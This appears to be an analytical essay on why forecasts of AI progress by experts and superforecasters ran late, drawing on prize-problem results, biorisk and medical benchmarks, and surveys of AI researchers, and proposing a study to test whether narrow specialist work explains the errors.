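The panel's forecast for 2027 will almost certainly count as good, even though AI has already solved two of the problems. A prize problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, which requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. The question could resolve as "yes" by the end of 2027 only if a solution had been published by the end of 2025, and none was.

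A 10% forecast will therefore earn an excellent Brier score. If the question had asked only whether AI would find a proof by then, the same forecast would have scored very badly. Mayland gave 2% because of the question's rules. Other panelists pointed out the same obstacle, but the median of 10% suggests that many did not account for it and instead estimated what AI could do.

The 2030 question is still open. For the answer to be "yes", the Clay Institute would have to accept a solution published in a qualifying outlet by the end of 2028. Alpöge released computer code and a short note, not a conventional paper, so mathematicians may first have to turn the proof into a journal article. The one prize awarded so far, for the Poincaré conjecture, came more than seven years after the solution appeared. A similar delay would make the panel's answer for 2030 "no" as well.

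The panel's rules also require that five mathematicians in the relevant field would agree that AI's part of the solution was original and important, and that people probably could not have produced it without AI. The Riemann proof looks likely to meet this condition, since Alpöge says that Claude's advances went beyond his own command of some of the mathematics. But on the day Alpöge announced it, Ravi Vakil of Stanford released a rival proof of about 900 pages by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* reports that several people have since used AI to help find possible errors in Masullo's proof. If he fixes them, a judge could argue that people were about to reach a proof anyway.

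The Navier–Stokes solution is harder to judge. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University questioned whether OpenAI had followed directions from his unpublished work with Alpöge, and OpenAI denied that it had. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI later credited both men for concurrent work on a related problem and says it will not claim the prize. Buckmaster credits the key ideas to two other mathematicians, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba.

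The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize for the Riemann proof. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports Bridson's comment that the institute wrote its rules "in a pre-AI era". The answer to the panel's question depends on whether the institute accepts the solution, not on who gets the money, but a long argument about credit could still delay it.

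Other forecasting questions on the same subject drew very different answers. In January 2025, 182 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 58% chance on *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, which counts a solution by anyone. At about the same time, 14 Metaculus forecasters gave a median of December 2033 on *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024). That question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so a proof that Alpöge steered might not count. The first forecast now looks successful and the second question may not resolve for years, but this doesn't show that the 182 forecasters understood AI better than the 14.

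### The virology forecasts

Around the start of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). It asked them when an AI system would match a top team of virologists on a written test of troubleshooting laboratory work. Most of the experts did not expect this before 2030. In July 2025 the institute reported that OpenAI's o3 model, released that April, appeared to have done it already.

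The event came within a few months of the survey, so the experts' forecasts were at least five years too late. Their knowledge of biology may have contributed to the error. An expert who spent years learning to work out why experiments fail may have assumed that a machine would also need years at the bench, when much of what the test required was available in text. But the superforecasters, who had no such experience to mislead them, did not foresee the result either. The test was also new, so neither group had a long series of scores to extrapolate.

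### When a test score did not carry over

Subject experts have a better record when they judge what a score means. Biologists have long objected that written answers don't test practical laboratory skill, and there is now some evidence for this. In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Some could use AI models and the others only the internet. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many completed the full series of laboratory tasks. The trial shows that a model's high score on a written test does not automatically give its users practical ability, though it tested novices with the models of mid-2025 and did not measure how much newer systems would help.

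Doctors often object that medical exams don't involve confused patients. Bean and colleagues tested this objection in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025) by giving written medical scenarios to about 1,300 members of the public. On their own, the AI models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group who could use any source they liked. The users often gave the models incomplete information or failed to pick out the right suggestion. A forecaster who relied on the 95% would have expected too much from the models in practice.

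Some panelists made the same kind of argument about AI-discovered drugs. Optimists noted that these drugs had done unusually well in Phase I trials, which mainly test safety. Others replied that the early ones had only average results in Phase II, where researchers begin to test whether a drug works. The median expert expected AI-discovered drugs to make up only 1.6% of the sales of recently approved drugs in 2027, rising to 25% in 2040. Superforecasters expected 45% in 2040. This was one of the few questions on which they expected more from AI than the experts did.

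Mathematicians have raised the same objection to AI's greatest successes in their field. The Navier–Stokes solution relies on a method that applies a force to the fluid. According to Scientific American, this solves the problem as the Clay Institute wrote it, but many experts have in mind a version without the force, and nobody knows whether the method can work without it. Someone outside the field could not have told the two versions apart. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result, which Understanding AI says would have been huge news on any other day.

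The Riemann proof has a different limitation. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, was excited that the question was settled but noted that no human yet fully understands the argument. Tao praised the progress but, according to The New Indian Express, said that mathematicians had "learned almost nothing mathematically" from it. Mathematicians value the prize problems largely for the new ideas their solutions should bring, and so far they have a verified answer without many of those ideas. Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof soon, and researchers have begun work on shorter versions.

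## Whether narrowness explains the errors

Mathematicians, virologists, AI specialists and superforecasters have all expected some AI results later than they came. Their jobs have little in common, so narrow technical work is unlikely to explain every error. Forecasters may also have given the question little thought, every group may share the same caution, the organisers may have posed the question badly, or progress may have sped up unforeseeably.

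Each explanation implies a pattern of errors across groups and across years, as the table shows.

| Explanation | Expected pattern across groups | Expected pattern across years |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow work | Researchers on one problem are later than researchers on general systems, and informed generalists do best | Late in every period |
| Little thought | People who spend longer on the question, or earn money for accuracy, do better | Scattered errors, early as well as late |
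| Shared caution | All groups are late by similar amounts | Late in every period, even when a faster trend is public |
| Badly posed questions | Answers depend more on the wording than on who answers | Errors shrink when questions have exact rules |
| Unforeseeable burst | All groups are late together | Small errors before the burst, large ones during it, small ones once people adjust |

More than one explanation can be true. Shared caution and a burst of progress also make similar predictions about groups, so only the timing of the errors can distinguish them.

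### Subfields and professions

Surveys have rarely recorded how narrow a respondent's work is, but some allow comparisons between subfields. If people judge all of AI by their own part of it, researchers in slow subfields should give later dates than those in fast ones. For *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh asked 200 authors from general AI conferences and 101 robotics researchers in early 2017 when a computer would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median AI author gave a 50% chance by 2061, and the median roboticist by 2065. Grace and colleagues calculated a comparable median of 2057 for the machine learning researchers in their 2016 survey.

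Machine learning had just had major successes with images, while robots still struggled with tasks like folding laundry, so people who extrapolated from their own area should have disagreed by much more than eight years. The milestone Walsh asked about was also easier to reach than HLMI as defined in the 2016 survey, so his respondents were probably more cautious than their dates suggest. In the 2023 survey, respondents from the venues that Grace and colleagues had added gave an HLMI date within three months of the other respondents' date.

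*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports small and rarely statistically significant differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. Economists do not work on technical problems in AI, so slow progress on one would not mislead them. If such work made computer scientists expect advances too late, economists should have forecast more progress than they did.

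Economists may get their picture of AI from computer scientists, through surveys and the press, and so inherit any errors that computer scientists made because their work was narrow. The forecasts alone can't rule this out, but the written reasons for them might, since experts and superforecasters wrote more than 600,000 words of these in the panel's first three surveys.

### Seniority, citations, employers and region

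Three surveys of conference authors also compared respondents by background. For the 2019 survey, Baobao Zhang and colleagues contacted everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before. *Forecasting AI Progress* relates 289 respondents' forecasts of human-level AI to their careers. The table shows how each characteristic changed the expected wait for human-level AI.

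| Characteristic | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer in the field | Slightly longer, not significant | Slightly shorter, not significant | No significant effect |
| More citations | Slightly shorter, not significant | Slightly longer, not significant | No significant effect |
| Academia, not industry | Not in the analysis | Slightly longer, not significant | No significant effect |
| First degree in Asia | 30 years, against 74 for North America | About 40% shorter than for North America | 11 years shorter than for everyone else |
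| Naming years for fixed probabilities, not the reverse | About 30% shorter | About 40% shorter | 50% shorter |

Seniority and citations had no consistent effect, and the estimated effects changed direction between 2016 and 2019. Peter's observation that experienced researchers gave later dates in 2016 is therefore weak evidence that they had learned to expect an outdated pace of progress. If experience made no difference, chance would produce a gap as large as the one in 2016 nearly half the time.

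The 2019 comparison between academics and industry researchers is weak evidence against Hoskins' view that universities are slow to see progress. Academics expected a wait about 9% longer, but the margin of error ran from about 22% shorter to 53% longer. If industry researchers expected a forty-year wait, academics could have expected one fifteen years longer without the survey detecting the difference.

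Region mattered far more than any career characteristic. In 2016, respondents with a first degree from China predicted HLMI in 28 years, while those with one from the United States predicted it in 76. The 2019 paper reports that predicted waits were 49% shorter for people with Asian degrees, but this treats a coefficient on a logarithm as a percentage, and the correct figure is nearer 40%. The paper also warns that none of its significant results would survive a correction for the number of comparisons it made. However, a gap in the same direction also appeared in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

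All these researchers had published at the same conferences, and many with Asian degrees were working or studying outside Asia, so there is no obvious reason why those with Asian degrees should have done broader research. The size of the gap also varied with the question. In 2016 both groups expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers in about ten years, but for shop sales staff, people with North American degrees expected this in 20 years and people with Asian degrees in 10. Something unrelated to narrow work can evidently shift a specialist's forecast by decades, though nobody has established what.

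### Researchers who aim at general AI

Comparing researchers who work directly on AGI with other AI researchers comes closer to a test of breadth. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* covers public predictions made since 2000, and gives a median of 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. This gap fits the narrowness claim, but the samples were tiny, with 13 predictions from AGI researchers and 16 from the others, as AI Impacts notes elsewhere.

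Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, explains why such data can't show who is right. AGI researchers may be overconfident about their own project, which would shorten all their predicted timelines in proportion. Optimists may choose to work on AGI, so the group would look like the more optimistic part of AI researchers as a whole. Or AGI researchers may know more, so their predictions might fall in a narrower range. She concludes that all three would look much the same on a graph and roughly fit the data.

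Older predictions are more informative because some of their dates have passed. For predictions made before 2000, AI Impacts gives a median predicted year of 1988 for AGI researchers and 2031 for other AI researchers, though it warns that these figures are noisy. The AGI researchers' median was decades too early, while the other researchers' median could still be about right. Working toward general AI therefore seems to have made people expect it sooner, whether or not it was near.

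*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a larger comparison, based on a survey of people at three conferences in 2018. Two were large general conferences, with 119 completed answers, and the third was on human-level AI, with 45. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks that people are paid for. After adjusting for job, region and gender, attendees of the human-level AI conference expected waits about half as long as the others did for the 90% and 99% levels. Whether someone was a student, an academic, an engineer or an executive made little difference.

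The team also found these attendees less uncertain, because fewer years separated their 10% and 90% dates. But a forecaster who halves the wait until every date also halves the gap between the dates. For a single system able to do 99% of tasks, the attendees' waits were 54% shorter and their ranges 53% narrower, so there is no sign that they were more certain relative to how long they expected to wait.

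Researchers who aim to build general AI can also have narrow experience, for example if they have spent ten years on a single design. The human-level AI conference included meetings on brain-inspired architectures and on combining neural networks with logic, neither of which has been the main route to today's leading systems. Its attendees may still prove right about when human-level AI will arrive, even if they were wrong about how to build it.

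### Effort and wording

In 2016, 33% of the conference authors asked had given little or very little thought to when something like HLMI would arrive, while 39% had given it a lot or a great deal. This could explain why their answers changed so much with the wording of the question. It doesn't explain why their forecasts were too late, because careless guesses should be too early about as often as too late.

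Paid forecasters who spent much longer on the questions also expected progress later than it came. Participants in the 2022 tournament had about four months, and both superforecasters and experts still thought Olympiad gold by 2025 very unlikely. In the panel's first three surveys, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes per survey and the median expert 44. The two groups' later forecasts of task length were almost identical, and both now look too low. The institute also found no systematic difference in expected AI progress between members of the public with better and worse forecasting records.

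Comparing people by how much they have thought about AI can be misleading. In 2023, 71% of those who had thought a lot about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, against 34% of those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues point out that worry may have led people to think about the subject, rather than the reverse. The same problem would affect a comparison of forecast dates.

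The form of the question affected the forecast dates more than seniority, citations or employer did, which is a reason to distrust any single date for HLMI. But badly posed questions can't be the main cause of the 2022 errors, because the questions about MATH and MMLU had exact rules and published scores, and forecasters still missed by wide margins. Unclear questions also don't consistently bias forecasts in one direction. They can make the same group look too early or too late, as the gap between the dates for HLMI and for the automation of all jobs shows.

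### When the errors occurred

Specialists' forecasts have not been late by similar amounts each time, as they should have been if narrow work always delayed them. Their 2016 forecasts were close to the right total for several years, the 2022 ones were far too late, and those made around the end of 2024 were mixed. On a strict count of public achievements, two of the 2016 milestones had happened by January 2022, while the 2016 respondents' forecasts implied about four, with a plausible range of one to seven. Respondents to the 2019 survey had expected between one and two of their milestones by then, and one had happened. By this count, neither group's forecasts were running late just before specialists made their worst errors in 2022.

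A burst of progress fits this timing well, since ChatGPT alone met five of the 2022 milestones. It is harder to say that nobody could have foreseen it. In the 2018 survey, respondents saw a chart in which the computing power used for major AI results had doubled every 3.5 months. Together they gave more than a 75% chance that this trend would continue for ten years, which would multiply computing power by about twenty billion. Since they expected enormous growth in computing, perhaps far too much, that growth can't have been the surprise. Most specialists seem to have missed how much larger models would be able to do, and few of the language researchers surveyed in 2022 thought that scale would be enough.

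Specialists had noticed some of the change. Between 2016 and 2019, their predicted date moved 29 years earlier for AI matching the best Putnam entrants and 25 years earlier for AI writing a best-selling novel, even though the 2019 question was stricter and required a public achievement.

A burst of progress can't explain the errors in the 2026 forecasts of task length, because METR had already published the faster trend. Every group on the panel expected slower growth than that trend, which is what shared caution would produce. But not all forecasters were cautious. AI Digest's respondents expected too much progress on SWE-Bench Verified, and the readers of a news article whom Walsh surveyed in 2017 put human-level AI at 2039, more than two decades before the specialists did. Those readers had chosen to answer after reading about a poker program that beat top players, so they may have been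 unusually impressed by AI.

Critics can adapt the narrowness claim to fit these years by arguing that narrow work did little harm to specialists' judgment of progress in 2016 but a lot in 2022. In 2016 most AI systems did one task, so a specialist's own area was a fair sample of the whole field. By 2022 single models were improving at many tasks at once, so a specialist who watched only one task saw less of what was happening. If this is right, people with a wider view should have judged progress better in 2022.

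The 2022 tournament seems to contradict this, because superforecasters are generalists and did worse than the AI experts on the AI questions. That result is strong evidence against the simple form of the claim but weaker evidence against the adapted version, because superforecasters follow many subjects but not necessarily many parts of AI. Many of the tournament's AI experts studied the risks of AI and may have followed the whole field more closely than a typical conference author does. Their lead could therefore be evidence that breadth within AI improves forecasts.

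### What the comparisons leave out

The strongest objection to this evidence is that none of the studies sorted people by how narrow their work was. One computer scientist on the panel may train general-purpose models, while another has spent a career on medical images. Suppose narrow researchers expect HLMI ten years later than broad ones do, and universities and companies employ the same mix of the two. The median dates for universities and companies would then be identical, and comparing them would not reveal the ten-year gap.

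Most of the comparisons also concern researchers' views, and groups with the same median view can differ in accuracy. Suppose five narrow researchers forecast next year's best score on a benchmark as 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 70%, and five broad ones forecast 36%, 38%, 40%, 42% and 44%. Both medians are 40%. If the score turns out to be 42%, the narrow researchers are wrong by about 20 points on average and the broad ones by about 3. A reader who consults one researcher can expect a much more accurate forecast from a broad one, but a comparison of medians would show no difference.

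Agreement about HLMI is even weaker evidence of accuracy on questions that have already been answered. In the 2019 survey, people who expected the nearer milestones sooner were no more likely to expect human-level AI sooner. Two groups could therefore give the same date for HLMI but very different dates for the milestones that would show which group forecasts better.

This reply protects the narrowness claim from refutation but gives no evidence for it. Supporting it would require showing that narrow researchers forecast later dates than broad ones on the same questions.

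### A study that would sort people by breadth

Researchers could start with existing data. Grace and colleagues have published the anonymised answers to their 2023 survey, so each person's milestone forecasts can be matched with their area of AI and how fast it has progressed. As the milestones happen, researchers could check whether people from slow or isolated areas had forecast later dates than the rest. They would have to combine many milestones to get enough forecasts, and a person's research area is only a rough measure of their breadth.

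A study designed to test this explanation would measure each researcher's breadth before anyone made a forecast. The organisers could count the different tasks in each person's papers over the previous five years, and record whether that person had trained or tested general-purpose models. They would then recruit equal numbers of narrow and broad researchers from universities, and do the same in companies, because company staff may have seen unreleased systems. Everyone would answer the same questions, with exact rules and closing dates six to 24 months away, and would earn money for accuracy.

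Some questions should cover areas where progress has been slow, such as household robots, or the study would reward anyone who is generally enthusiastic about AI. Each narrow researcher should forecast some questions in their own subfield and some outside it. If narrow work hides progress elsewhere, their forecasts should be about right within their subfield and too late outside it, and broad researchers should show a smaller gap. If narrow researchers' forecasts are equally late in both, an outdated sense of the pace of progress or plain caution is more likely. If everyone's forecasts are late in one year and nobody's are in the next, a burst of progress is the better explanation, so the organisers would have to repeat the study for several years.

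Recruiting enough people is feasible. Judging by the margin of error in the 2019 survey, about 1,400 usable answers would give an 80% chance of detecting a 25% difference between two groups' expected waits, and the 2023 survey received 1,714 on HLMI. Paying that many people to forecast repeatedly would be expensive, but a study using short-range questions with known answers might need fewer.

Even a clear difference might not be caused by the work itself, because people choose what they work on. A researcher may have moved to general-purpose models because she already expected them to improve quickly. The organisers could test this by following people who change jobs during the study and comparing their forecasts before and after the move. If a researcher already forecast earlier dates than her colleagues while she worked on a single problem, the broader work did not cause the difference.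 If her forecasts became earlier only after a year on general systems, and those of the colleagues who stayed did not, narrow work would be a much more plausible cause of the later forecasts.
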